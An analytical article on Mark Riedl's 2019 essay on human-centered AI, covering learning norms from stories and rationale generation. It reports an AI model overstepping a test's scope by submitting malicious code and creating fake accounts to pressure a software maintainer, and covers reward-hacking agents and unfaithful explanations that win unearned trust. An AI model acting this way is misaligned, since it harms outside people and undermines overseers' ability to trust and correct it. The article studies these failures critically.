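# Mark Riedl's essay "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning"

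## The essay and its definition of human-centered AI

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019) is a four-page essay by the computer scientist Mark Riedl about artificial intelligence (AI) that ordinary people use or live alongside. Riedl holds that such systems must understand people, including their social norms, and must help people without technical training understand the systems. Other researchers were already using the term "human-centered AI" when he wrote. Riedl gave it a short definition and argued from the way people understand one another to the design of machines.

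As of December 2026, Riedl is a professor in the School of Interactive Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and directs the university's Machine Learning Center, according to Georgia Tech's *Fascinating* (2026). On the website of his group, the *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Lab* (formerly Entertainment Intelligence), he lists projects including story generation, explainable AI and value alignment (making AI systems pursue only goals that benefit people).

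Riedl posted a preprint of the essay on 31 January 2019. The published version appeared in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, volume 1, issue 1, pages 33 to 36, according to the reference list of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field. The same issue opens with an editorial by Yan, Gaspar and Zhu (2019), *Emerging technologies, human behavior, and human behavior and emerging technologies*. In *New Article Published in Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, BI Norwegian Business School described the journal as newly launched and mentioned a special issue of perspectives from behavioral scientists. That readership probably explains why Riedl defines terms that a computing audience would take for granted.

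Riedl calls the essay a "desiderata", a statement of things one would want. It contains no experiment. All twelve references are to work in computing, two of them co-written by Riedl, although theory of mind, the idea central to the argument, comes from psychology. The introduction, where he sets out his premises, has no citations; they begin when he discusses each capacity in detail. The last sentence of the published abstract is incomplete. It lists issues of social responsibility such as fairness and transparency but ends without a verb. Riedl completes the point in his conclusion, where he says he thinks many of the qualities people want from socially responsible systems can be derived from the two capacities.

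### Basic concepts

Riedl counts as AI any algorithm that performs a task a person could reasonably think requires intelligence when a human does it. This includes speech assistants, self-driving cars, online shopping recommenders and computer-controlled video game characters. An *agent* is an intelligent system that can make some decisions on its own, based on goals it has been given. Most of the problems Riedl describes arise because a person provides the goal and the agent chooses the details.

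*Machine learning* is an approach to building such systems so that they adapt their behavior based on data. In one branch, *reinforcement learning*, the system learns by trial and reward. Riedl does not define reinforcement learning in the essay, but he cites an experiment that depends on it. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) gives the standard formal account. The world has a set of states S, and the agent has a set of actions A. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R assigns a number to taking an action in a state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A policy π: S → A assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time.

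Harrison and Riedl used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected discounted future reward from taking that action in that state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward it just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate for the new state. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to a motive in the everyday sense, so it illustrates well what Riedl means when he calls machine problem-solving alien.

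The essay defines a *black box* as a system whose algorithms the user cannot know, or one too complicated to inspect easily. These obstacles are separate, so a bank could publish the code for its loan-approval software and a customer might still be unable to work out why it turned her down.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. Someone who sees a colleague pick up an umbrella concludes that the colleague expects rain and is about to go outside. People make such inferences constantly, mostly without noticing.

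### The definition

Riedl defines human-centered AI twice. In the abstract, it is "a perspective on AI and ML" (machine learning) in which algorithms must be designed "with awareness that they are part of a larger system ...". In the introduction, he replaces "algorithms" with "intelligent systems" and "humans" with "human stake-holders", whom he identifies as users, operators, clients and other people in close proximity. This longer version is more informative because people in close proximity include those who never chose to use the system, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) includes the shorter version alongside several rival definitions.

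Riedl defines human-centered AI loosely, as a perspective. He offers no test for whether a system is human-centered and no way to compare how human-centered two systems are. It is also unclear whose awareness he means. The most natural reading is that designers should be aware of the people around whatever they build, yet the two capacities he goes on to ask for belong to the system itself. An engineer could satisfy the definition by studying her users carefully and adding a stop button, even if the system had no understanding of people. The two capacities therefore do not follow from the definition alone, and Riedl needs a further argument for them.

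### The argument

The argument occupies two paragraphs of the introduction. Riedl does not number its steps, but they come apart easily:

1. People predict what other people will do by means of a theory of mind.
2. Theory of mind breaks down with intelligent systems, because these solve problems in ways that are alien to people without training in computing.
3. People are equally opaque to intelligent systems, which did not grow up in a society and so lack the beliefs and norms that give human behavior its context.
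4. Each side therefore needs help to understand the other. Systems need a theory of mind about people that includes sociocultural norms (the mostly unwritten expectations about behavior that members of a society share), and they must be able to produce explanations that non-experts can understand.

Few readers will dispute premise 1. Riedl doesn't fully explain what he infers from it until his conclusion, where he observes that non-experts fall back on their theory of mind when they deal with a machine, so they bring to it expectations that fit a person.

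Premise 2 covers machines that are working properly. Riedl writes that a system can reach an unusual or unexpected solution "even when working as intended", so better engineering would not remove the difficulty. Openness would not remove it either. He says that a black box makes the problem worse, but he attributes the problem to how the system solves problems, and a system with nothing hidden would still be alien to someone who cannot read it. The premise is weaker on the question of degree, because people predict much familiar software well enough for daily use by habit, without any theory of its mind. "Breaks down" fits best where habit gives no guidance, as when a system is used in a new situation or does something it has never done before.

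In premise 3, Riedl distinguishes understanding people from understanding language. He notes that research on how machines understand people mostly concerns whether a system responds appropriately to speech and text. But a system could process every word correctly and still misjudge what the speaker wants, because sociocultural beliefs influence people unconsciously and speakers leave them out. Humans absorb those beliefs by growing up among other humans, which machines do not do. Riedl uses the word "equally", but the two cases differ, since people apply to the machine a theory made for something else, whereas the machine, as he describes it, has no theory at all. Explanations can correct people's mistaken picture of the machine, but the machine still has to learn a picture of people.

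The conclusion rests on two further assumptions. Riedl states the first, which is that more and more people who are not experts in computing are interacting with these systems. Some do so knowingly, as with Siri or Alexa, and others unknowingly, as when an algorithm approves a bank loan. He leaves the second unstated, which is that the machine should do most of the adapting. He does not weigh the alternatives of teaching people more about the machines or restricting some machines to trained staff. The second assumption looks reasonable for a speech assistant that anyone can buy, but it is less obvious for equipment that only certified operators run.

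Riedl is cautious about how much the capacities would achieve. A system that models norms "may be able to" interpret ambiguous behavior and anticipate what people need. At a minimum, such systems may make fewer mistakes about things people take for granted, and so be safer to have nearby. He suggests that a system may "someday" be able to check its own conduct against ethical norms of fairness. He mostly asks questions about explanation, such as what people need to know about a system before they can trust its decisions. He also allows that there may be other critical capacities he has not addressed, so his argument, if it succeeds, shows that these two are necessary but not that they are sufficient.

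### What human-centered AI does not mean

Riedl reports that some researchers and practitioners had started to use "human-centered AI" for systems designed with social responsibility in mind, meaning fairness, accountability, interpretability and transparency. He agrees that these matter but argues that the term can cover more, and he wants to identify the factors that make people need fairness and transparency in the first place.

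In August 2017, Riedl spoke at a workshop on machine analysis for the US intelligence community. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). According to the summary of his talk in the National Academies' *Session 8*, he distinguished "artificial intelligence ethics", which concerns the proper use of the technology in society, from "ethical artificial intelligence", which concerns how to make the systems themselves safer. The 2019 essay is almost entirely about ethical AI. In comments about the year 2019 that Georgia Tech gathered from its researchers, Riedl also hoped that the field would start to frame the debate over proper use in terms of human rights, which the essay does not mention.

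Riedl also rejects the other misreading, that a human-centered machine must think like a human. He says the algorithm need not be "cognitively plausible", meaning that it need not reproduce the processes of a human mind. This answers a question from his introduction, whether designers must build systems that solve problems more like humans do or can augment existing algorithms. Both of his main examples augment existing algorithms. Learning from stories changes what a reinforcement learner is rewarded for, but not its learning procedure. Rationales, which explain a decision after the fact in words a person might use, come from a second system added to the one that made the decision. Riedl never defines "understanding" people, but on this view it seems to mean little more than predicting them well and acting as they expect.

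### Where the two-way framing came from

Most of these ideas already appear in Riedl (2016), a position paper titled *Computational Narrative Intelligence: A Human-Centered Goal for Artificial Intelligence*. It argued for giving computers the ability to craft, tell and understand stories and to respond to them emotionally. Riedl wrote that assistants such as Siri and Cortana strike their users as "an *alien* sort of intelligence". Their decisions can be hard to understand, and they often fail because they cannot understand what the user is trying to do. The paper thus contains premises 2 and 3 of the later essay. It also contains an early form of the explaining capacity, since Riedl conjectured that non-experts would more easily follow an explanation told as a narrative, which could also describe what would have happened under different circumstances.

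In the 2016 position paper, Riedl wanted machines that were better at understanding their users, easier for those users to understand, and "more human-like". In the 2019 essay he kept the first two aims but warned against one version of the third. The positions are compatible, because a machine can act like a person without thinking like one, but the emphasis changed. Stories were the subject of the 2016 paper, but in the essay they are one of several sources of common knowledge, along with cartoons, photographs, video, news and encyclopedias.

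Riedl connects stories to norms through *machine enculturation*, which he defines as instilling social norms, customs, values and etiquette into computers so that they relate to people more readily and avoid harming them, physically or psychologically, or causing social disruption. He argues that there is no user manual for humanity to scan into a computer, an image also used in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a Georgia Tech press release about the research. Programmers cannot write such a manual because they cannot list every value that applies in a domain as complex as the real world, so the machine would have to learn values from examples. Every culture already has such examples in its fables, novels and films, where protagonists doing anything from eating in a restaurant to saving the world mostly enact their society's values.

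Riedl expected learning from stories to be difficult because people leave out what they assume everyone knows. A news report of a bank robbery contains the details that set it apart from other robberies, so a system trained on such reports would never learn what all robberies have in common. Stories also jump about in time and include actions that a machine cannot perform, but they often state what a character is thinking, which a camera could not record. Riedl saw two ways to deal with the omissions. A system could treat a surprising event in a story as evidence of what normally happens, or researchers could pay large numbers of people online to write deliberately typical stories about a given situation.

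For machine enculturation, Riedl's 2019 essay cites a 2016 paper he wrote with his Georgia Tech colleague Brent Harrison. In that paper they describe their aim as "believable behavior" and mention sociocultural values only in the closing sentence. Its companion from the same year, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, defines value alignment as a property of an agent that can only pursue goals beneficial to humans. It adds that successful alignment should ensure that a highly general AI cannot harm people, intentionally or not. The essay neither cites this companion paper nor uses the words "value alignment", but it is linked to alignment research through the method that the two 2016 papers share.

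Riedl gives no reason for dropping the term, but his 2017 talk suggests one. According to the National Academies' summary, he distinguished two forms of value alignment. The strong form would keep robots from ever harming humans, intentionally or unintentionally. In the weak form, systems share human values and behave accordingly. He thought the strong form, which is close to what he and Harrison had asked for in 2016, was nearly impossible, and he found the weak form more reasonable. The weak form also fits the essay better, since Riedl promises only machines that are "less likely to make mistakes".

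## Systems that understand people: unstated goals and learning from stories

Riedl wants machines to understand people partly to prevent *commonsense goal failures*, in which a system does what someone told it to do but violates a part of the goal that the person left unsaid. In his example, a sick person sends a robot to a pharmacy for a prescription drug and wants it back as quickly as possible. The robot walks behind the counter, takes the drug and returns home. It has met the request and saved time and money, but it has robbed the pharmacy. The person didn't mention paying because no human messenger would need to be told.

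Riedl treats this as a different problem from misunderstanding. Better speech recognition would keep the robot from mishearing the name of the drug, but even a perfect transcript of the pharmacy request would not contain the missing instruction.

### Corrupted rewards and the operator's fault

Riedl notes that this failure is also called a corrupted goal or corrupted reward. He takes the term from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that observe a reward different from the true one. In each state s, a corruption function C_s turns the true reward r into the observed reward C_s(r). In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game earns a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but it loses every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the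 shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

The pharmacy robbery fits this scheme, because being at home with a stolen drug has a high observed reward and a low true one, much like circling the lagoon. The shower robot does not fit Riedl's definition of commonsense goal failure. Even if its owner had spelled out every detail of what she wanted, the damaged sensor would still have given the wrong reading. Commonsense goal failure is therefore only one form of corrupted reward. Other forms can need different solutions, since teaching the robot social conventions would not fix its sensor.

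Everitt and colleagues also assessed learning values from stories, which they credit to Riedl and Harrison, and judged it one of the two safest methods they compared. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a falsely high reading against. A story can tell the agent about a state while it is in a different one. They proved that if at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can still learn the true reward of every state, provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states (three is enough when q is 1). In the second case, most of the observations must be correct.

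The proof suits faulty sensors, which distort information in particular places. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice of stories can also introduce systematic errors, and a majority vote does not remove those. If every storyteller leaves out the same step, the majority version will also lack it. Omissions of this kind cause commonsense goal failures in the first place.

Riedl blames the failure on the human operator, not the AI system. This is a reasonable account of the cause, because the robot satisfied the request it received, but holding the operator responsible conflicts with other parts of the essay. Riedl accepts that nobody can list all the rules of society, so no operator could have given complete instructions, least of all a sick person at home. He also writes that people provide the goals while "the system is responsible for choosing and executing the details", and walking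 behind the counter is one of those details. He does not mention the designer here, although his definition of human-centered AI is mainly about what designers should do. Whoever sold a robot that takes everyday requests literally seems more at fault than the customer.

### How an agent learns from stories

Riedl's solution is to give systems the commonsense knowledge that members of a society share. Some of it is declarative, such as the fact that cars drive on the right. The rest is *procedural knowledge*, which is knowledge of the usual steps in an activity, such as that a waiter does not bring the bill until a customer asks for it. Both examples hold only in some countries, which supports his view that this knowledge belongs to a particular culture. Researchers had built databases of declarative facts, including CYC and ConceptNet, but these were incomplete. Riedl also saw a shortage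 of procedural knowledge that machines could use.

Stories could fill the gap, since people who write about a restaurant or a wedding usually describe what happens there. Harrison and Riedl proposed a method with five steps:

1. People write stories about one situation, such as buying medicine.
2. A program turns the stories into a *plot graph*, a compact map of their events that shows which must come first and which exclude each other. It can also mark events as optional. The program compares events in pairs across all the stories, which filters out most slips by individual writers.
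3. The program lists every story that the plot graph permits and arranges them as a tree. Each node stands for one unique story up to that point. The agent's place in the tree becomes part of its description of the world, so it can keep track of what it has done.
4. The agent earns a reward whenever it moves to a new event in the tree. The designer picks a base reward and multiplies it by the share of stories in which the event occurs.
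5. The agent practices by trial and error. It works out for itself the steps that the stories omit, such as walking from one building to the next.

Harrison and Riedl wanted the agent to be able to depart from the stories when another route reaches the goal more efficiently. The system therefore treats social norms as preferences, which a large enough reward for something else could outweigh.

### Pharmacy World

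Harrison and Riedl tested the method in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent must bring home either strong drugs, which require money and a prescription, or weak drugs, which require only money. It can steal the money and the drugs, but it can get a prescription only through a medical examination, which fails a quarter of the time. The plot graph generated 213 stories, which formed a tree of 827 nodes. The base reward was 10, weighted by how often an event occurs, and every other state earned −1. Training lasted 200,000 episodes.

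The calculation below is illustrative, and only the 10 and the −1 come from the experiment. It assumes five events on the buying route occur in every story (leaving home, going to the bank, withdrawing money, going to the pharmacy and returning home) and three occur in half the stories (visiting the clinic, getting a prescription and buying the strong drugs). The thief earns a story reward only for leaving home, because going straight to the pharmacy skips events that must come before it.

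| | Buying | Stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for story events | 5 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 65 | 10 |
| Other steps, at −1 each | −12 | −6 |
| **Total with story rewards** | **53** | **4** |
| **Total with 30 for bringing home drugs and −1 for every step** | 30 − 20 = **10** | 30 − 7 = **23** |

With the simpler reward in the last row, stealing the drugs scores higher because it is shorter. With story rewards, stealing scores lower, even though taking the drugs carries the same penalty as any other step outside the story.

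The trained agent bought drugs in every case. It went to the clinic, then the bank, then the pharmacy. If the first examination failed, it tried the doctor's office, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. If the two examinations are independent, it would buy the weak drugs about 6% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than Riedl's essay suggests. Harrison and Riedl used no written stories. They built the plot graph and matched its events to the game by hand, and theft was missing from the graph because they had not included it. Riedl, however, writes that the agents used written stories as training demonstrations and learned not to steal because most stories mention payment. Harrison and Riedl also report no run without story rewards. They argue that an ordinary agent would steal because stealing takes the fewest actions, which is plausible in such a simple world. They counted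 the result as a success because the agent's behavior stayed within the graph that had generated its rewards, so the experiment mainly confirms that the agent learned to pursue those rewards.

Harrison and Riedl included the weak drugs so that an agent that failed to get a prescription would not have to steal to finish. Pharmacy World therefore never tests what the agent does when it has no lawful way to reach the goal.

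The companion paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, set out the broader hypothesis that an AI able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. Riedl was more modest about the working system, Quixote. According to a forum thread with the same title as the paper, he said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. In the press release, also of that title, he said that the technique was best for robots with a limited purpose and called it a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning.

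### Robbery World

A second experiment used real stories and included the comparison missing from Pharmacy World. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) trained Quixote to act out a bank robbery with a robber named John, a teller named Sally and the police. Together, the characters had 97 possible actions. Quixote was trained on 60 stories by online workers, whom earlier researchers had asked to describe a bank robbery in simple sentences. After cleaning, the stories produced about 350,000 possible plots, most of which had the same events in a slightly different order.

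Harrison and Riedl first trained agents without stories. When they rewarded any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded John for leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. Neither sequence matched a plot from the stories.

Quixote then had to work out which game actions corresponded to which story events. It compared the wording of the two and accepted a match when their similarity passed a threshold. With matches made by hand, the agent followed one of the plots. The automatic matches gave mixed results:

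| Similarity threshold | Plots kept | Nodes in tree | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Follows a plot, but without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the result with matches made by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Follows a plot on paper, but with odd actions |

At 0.6, Quixote accepted matches that made no sense. John could earn the reward for many different story events by showing Sally his gun. This behavior still met the formal test of success because the recorded events formed a plot from the collection. Harrison and Riedl conceded, however, that most people would find it unnatural.

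Robbery World also undermines a premise of the 2019 essay. Riedl argues that story-trained agents avoid antisocial behavior because most stories show people behaving well. In Robbery World the typical story is an armed crime, and an agent that learns it well commits the crime. The agent without stories took the money without threatening anyone. According to the press release, Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist, but in these stories the protagonist is the robber. The method teaches an agent what usually happens in a situation, which matches what people approve of only if someone has chosen suitable stories.

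### Later work on norms and stories

The stories also have to contain the norm. Writers omit what they assume everyone knows, as Riedl acknowledged in 2016, so ordinary stories are likely to lack the same knowledge that commands lack. He noted that many children's books and television shows are an exception because they explain common situations, such as a visit to the doctor.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), by Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues including Riedl and Harrison, followed that lead. The researchers used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus improperly. Unlike the robbery stories, the strip includes bad conduct and labels it. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns and trained several programs on half of the sentences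 to tell proper from improper behavior. The best program, a version of the language model BERT, classified 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% for BERT without this training. Twenty human participants agreed with the comic's labels 81.8% of the time, so the trained model matched this comic's standards more closely than they did.

The model did less well on other material. It correctly classified 74.1% of sentences from *Plotto*, an old handbook of story plots, and 65.0% from summaries of science fiction. The *Plotto* figure overstates the model's performance, since two simpler programs reached about the same accuracy after extra training on *Plotto* but scored barely above chance on a measure that corrects for lopsided data. BERT did clearly better on that measure, so some knowledge carried over. Frazier and colleagues acknowledged that the comic reflects American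 norms and that their model judges each sentence without its context. They also warned that someone could swap the labels to produce a model that favors bad behavior.

A classifier only judges descriptions of behavior. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), another project with Riedl, returned to agents that act, and needed only one story instead of dozens. A program turns the story into a set of simple facts, such as "you drink coffee". As the agent plays a text-based game, it builds a similar set of facts about the game world and earns extra reward for each new fact that matches the story. The order of events does not matter, and the agent can ignore anything in the story that the game lacks.

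The researchers tested the method in games about getting ready for work, buying clothes and seeing a doctor. Agents with and without a story won equally often, but those with a story took more steps. They took about 16 steps instead of 7 to get ready for work, because they did things like eating breakfast first. Human judges thought the story-trained agent showed more common sense in the work game (64% against 9%, with the rest undecided) and the shopping game (67% against 8%). The difference in the doctor game was not statistically significant.

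Riedl also predicted that people would find such behavior more recognizable. But when the same judges said which agent's actions they could better understand given the goal, their answers showed no clear difference. Some preferred the agent without a story because its shorter path was easier to follow.

Peng and colleagues also wrote stories about a thief, a thug, an adventurer and a bum, and most judges could identify the character from the agent's behavior. As in Robbery World, the method works equally well for bad conduct. In another test, ChatGPT wrote the stories. It sometimes mentioned objects that did not exist in the game, but judges again saw more common sense in the resulting agents in both everyday games they assessed. So by 2023, a language model could supply much of the everyday procedural knowledge that Riedl had found scarce in 2019.

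### Knowing a norm and following it

Current language models have learned from far more text than Quixote used, so they are a harder test of Riedl's idea. If commonsense goal failures come from missing knowledge, models that have the knowledge should largely avoid them, but an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests that they don't.

AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.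 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

This was partly a commonsense goal failure of the kind Riedl described. Cyber Daily, a security news site, quoted AISI as saying that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). A configuration error also left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI said had pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. Harrison and Riedl avoided this situation in Pharmacy World by always leaving the weak drugs for sale.

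In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and also questioned the model about the situation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so ignorance does not explain what it did. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

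Two findings weaken the defense that the model made a factual mistake. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated, in which case deceiving them would wrong nobody. But Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons for thinking so invalid, and AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The conditions were unusual, and the model did not behave this way in 34 of the 43 original runs, but knowing the norm was not enough to make it reliable.

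The agent in Pharmacy World was the reverse case. It had no concept of theft, yet it never stole, because its rewards favored buying. Riedl's essay treats having commonsense knowledge as if it led to acting on it. In his own experiments, rewards connected the knowledge to the agent's behavior, and a model that learns norms from text still needs something to make it follow them. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

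## Systems that explain themselves to people: rationales and remedy

Even a system that knows social norms will sometimes make a mistake or puzzle the people around it. Riedl expects them to ask, "Why did you do that?" The second capacity he wants is for the system to give an answer that people without technical training can use.

In 2019, most research on explaining neural networks served specialists. Some researchers generated images that activate particular parts of a network, while others masked parts of the data to see how the output changed. Riedl notes that even AI experts can struggle to interpret neural networks, and that this research mainly helps them find and fix faults.

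### Remedy

Riedl argues that non-experts usually want *remedy*, the ability to correct a perceived failure or seek compensation for it. Perceived failures include cases where the system did nothing wrong but violated the user's expectations.

Riedl says that the first step in remedy is getting enough information to choose what to do. If a delivery robot stops halfway down a corridor, for example, its owner needs to know whether a sensor is dirty, a wheel has jammed or the map is out of date, because each problem calls for a different response. Riedl lists similar causes, including biased data. He adds that in many cases the information is itself the remedy, because it corrects the user's understanding of the system or serves as an admission of failure. If the robot stopped to let someone pass, its owner needs only to be told that. An explanation is not enough, however, for a customer whose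 bank wrongly refused her a loan, because she still doesn't have the loan.

In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Upol Ehsan, who worked with Riedl on explanation at Georgia Tech, recalls that a technology company hired him because its security analysts were ignoring an AI system for managing firewalls. The system was accurate and explained its decisions, so the company assumed that it needed better explanations. But the analysts objected that they would take the blame if the system was wrong and had no legitimate way to contest it. Ehsan says that use rose sharply after his team let analysts see what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and why. He gives no figures, but his account supports Riedl's view that users care more about remedy than about the system's inner workings.

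### Rationales and faithful explanations

Riedl first considers having the system describe its own algorithm. A reinforcement learner could truthfully explain an action by saying that, over many trials, that action had proved the most likely to maximize future reward. But it could give the same explanation for almost everything it does, so the user would learn very little.

Riedl turns instead to how people explain their decisions. They can't report the neural activity behind a decision, so they put together a plausible account afterwards, and their listeners accept it knowing that it is not an exact record. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues had already drawn this analogy between human and machine explanations in *Rationalization* (2017), noting that such accounts still give others some insight into a person's mind. Riedl calls such an account a *rationale*. A machine's rationale is what a human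 would say after behaving as the machine did in the same situation.

The experiment behind this part of the essay comes from *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), which Riedl co-authored. The paper distinguishes rationales from *interpretability*, the degree to which a person can draw conclusions about how a model performs on particular inputs. A *faithful explanation* differs from both because it must correctly report what caused the output.

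Suppose an agent trained by Q-learning is playing a game in which a frog crosses a road. It estimates the future reward at 4.1 for moving up and 3.8 for moving left, so it moves up. "Up had the highest estimate" is a faithful but unhelpful explanation. "The road ahead was clear" is a rationale, and it is faithful only if the clear road raised the estimate. If an engineer can predict the move by reading the agent's table of estimates, the model is interpretable to her, even without an explanation.

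Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationale generation gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in return for an immediate answer, and that users who need a deeper explanation may need other techniques as well. They dropped the earlier term "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses.

The trade-off makes rationales less useful for remedy, because the owner of the stalled robot needs to know the actual cause and a rationale may not include it. A program that learned from human players how to explain moves would probably not report a broken sensor, because the players never had a broken sensor to explain. Rationales are better for reassuring a user who is puzzled by correct behavior than for helping her repair a fault.

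### How the Frogger system works

Ehsan and colleagues used the arcade game *Frogger*, in which the player steers a frog through traffic and then across a river on floating logs. For an earlier version of their system, the team had collected 225 explanations from 12 people and written a grammar to produce additional, artificial ones, according to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020). For the 2019 version, they wanted only natural speech.

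Sixty people played a modified game that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain the move aloud. Software transcribed the explanations, which the players could then correct. This produced more than 2,000 examples, each pairing a move and the state of the game with the player's reason.

The researchers then trained a neural network of a type common in machine translation. Its input is a sequence of symbols, X = x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ, that describes the objects on the board and the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. The network's encoder condenses this sequence into numbers. Its decoder uses them to produce a sequence of words, Y = y₁, y₂, ..., yₘ, giving more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the wording.

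Riedl describes this as translating the agent's "internal state" into language, but the network's input contains only the state of the game and the move, not the agent's estimates of future reward, which determine a Q-learner's choice. The network therefore learns what a player would probably say after making that move on that board. It would produce the same words for two agents that made that move for different reasons.

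The team built a narrow-view version, which received a 7 × 7 window around the frog, and a full-view version, which received the whole board. The window was all that a Q-learning agent needed to play well. To stop the full-view version from relying on accidental patterns, the researchers gave each square a 20% chance of being replaced by a dummy value. For the same move to the right, the narrow-view version produced a rationale about cars to the left and in front. The full-view version produced one about getting closer to the center to have more time to react to a car from either side.

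### The two user studies

In the first study, 128 people watched five short videos of the frog making a move. Half of them judged the narrow version and half the full version. Each video came with three rationales: one from the network, one that three researchers had chosen as the best from the human players, and one picked at random from the players' explanations. Participants rated each rationale on a five-point scale for four qualities:

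- whether it gave them confidence in the character's ability to do its task
- whether it looked as if a human had made it
- whether it adequately justified the move
- whether it helped them understand the behavior

The generated rationales scored well above the random ones on all four measures, and below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random baseline is easy to beat. A randomly chosen rationale usually belongs to some other moment in the game, so the result mainly confirms that the generated ones fit the scene. The human-likeness ratings are also hard to interpret, because some participants took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors.

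In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions directly. The researchers asked which version gave them more confidence, and which style they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected. The counts cover 63 of the 65 participants.

| Question | Chose narrow view | Chose full view |
|---|---|---|
| More confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
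| Better after a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| Better after an unexpected action | 18 | 45 |

Participants liked that the full-view rationales were detailed and seemed to show the agent planning ahead. One said that knowing the agent's plans would help catch mistakes early. Another expected to find the faulty step in the reasoning and fix it. Both assumed that the rationales matched the agent's actual reasoning, which the method does not guarantee.

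The version they preferred was also less closely tied to the agent. Ehsan and Riedl write that the narrow version reflects what the agent is considering, whereas they expected the full version to use information that the algorithm ignores. A rationale about traffic on the far side of the board could therefore sound thoughtful even though that traffic had no effect on the agent's choice.

### The essay's summary of the results

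Riedl reports in the essay that human-like rationales give non-experts more trust in the robots and other autonomous systems they operate, along with a sense of rapport, familiarity and comfort. The studies support only part of this. Ehsan and colleagues measured confidence, which is close to trust, and some participants said they preferred rationales that matched how they would have explained the move, which is a kind of familiarity. But the researchers did not measure rapport or comfort. *Rationalization* describes rapport as a potential benefit of human-like communication, and the 2019 study repeats this as a reason for the research. The participants also watched videos rather than operating a system, and the companion robot was imaginary.

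In the preprint of the essay, the same sentence seems to contain a slip. Riedl writes that the rationales have these effects "despite being true reflections" of the system's internal processes. "Despite" makes sense only if he meant "despite *not* being true reflections", which is what he argues in the rest of the passage.

A more serious limitation is that the moves in the videos came from human players. The researchers fed these moves into the network, which generated explanations as if an agent had made them, so the rationales had no machine decision to describe. Using human moves also made the task easier, because people can readily understand them, whereas Riedl's argument starts from the claim that machines reach solutions that seem alien to non-experts. The studies don't show whether a network trained on human explanations could explain a truly strange move or would just produce an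 ordinary reason for it.

The evidence concerns how people felt about the rationales. No one tested whether the rationales helped people predict or correct the agent. Researchers could have tested remedy by giving the agent a hidden fault and asking participants to find it, with and without rationales.

### Unwarranted trust

A persuasive but unfaithful rationale can earn trust that a system does not deserve. Participants in the Frogger studies could compare each rationale with the board, and one reported very low confidence in rationales that mentioned objects that weren't there. This suggests that visible errors can reduce trust, which partly answers a question Riedl leaves open in the essay about how incorrect rationales affect it. Participants could not use the board to catch a rationale that described it correctly but gave the wrong cause for the move.

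Defenders of rationales can reply that people manage well enough with imperfect accounts from each other. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* argues that people trust others without understanding their neurons because others can justify themselves, respond to criticism and stay consistent. The comparison is fair, but although the Frogger system offered justifications, users could not challenge one or ask for another. Riedl himself says that rationales cannot answer a user who asks for elaboration.

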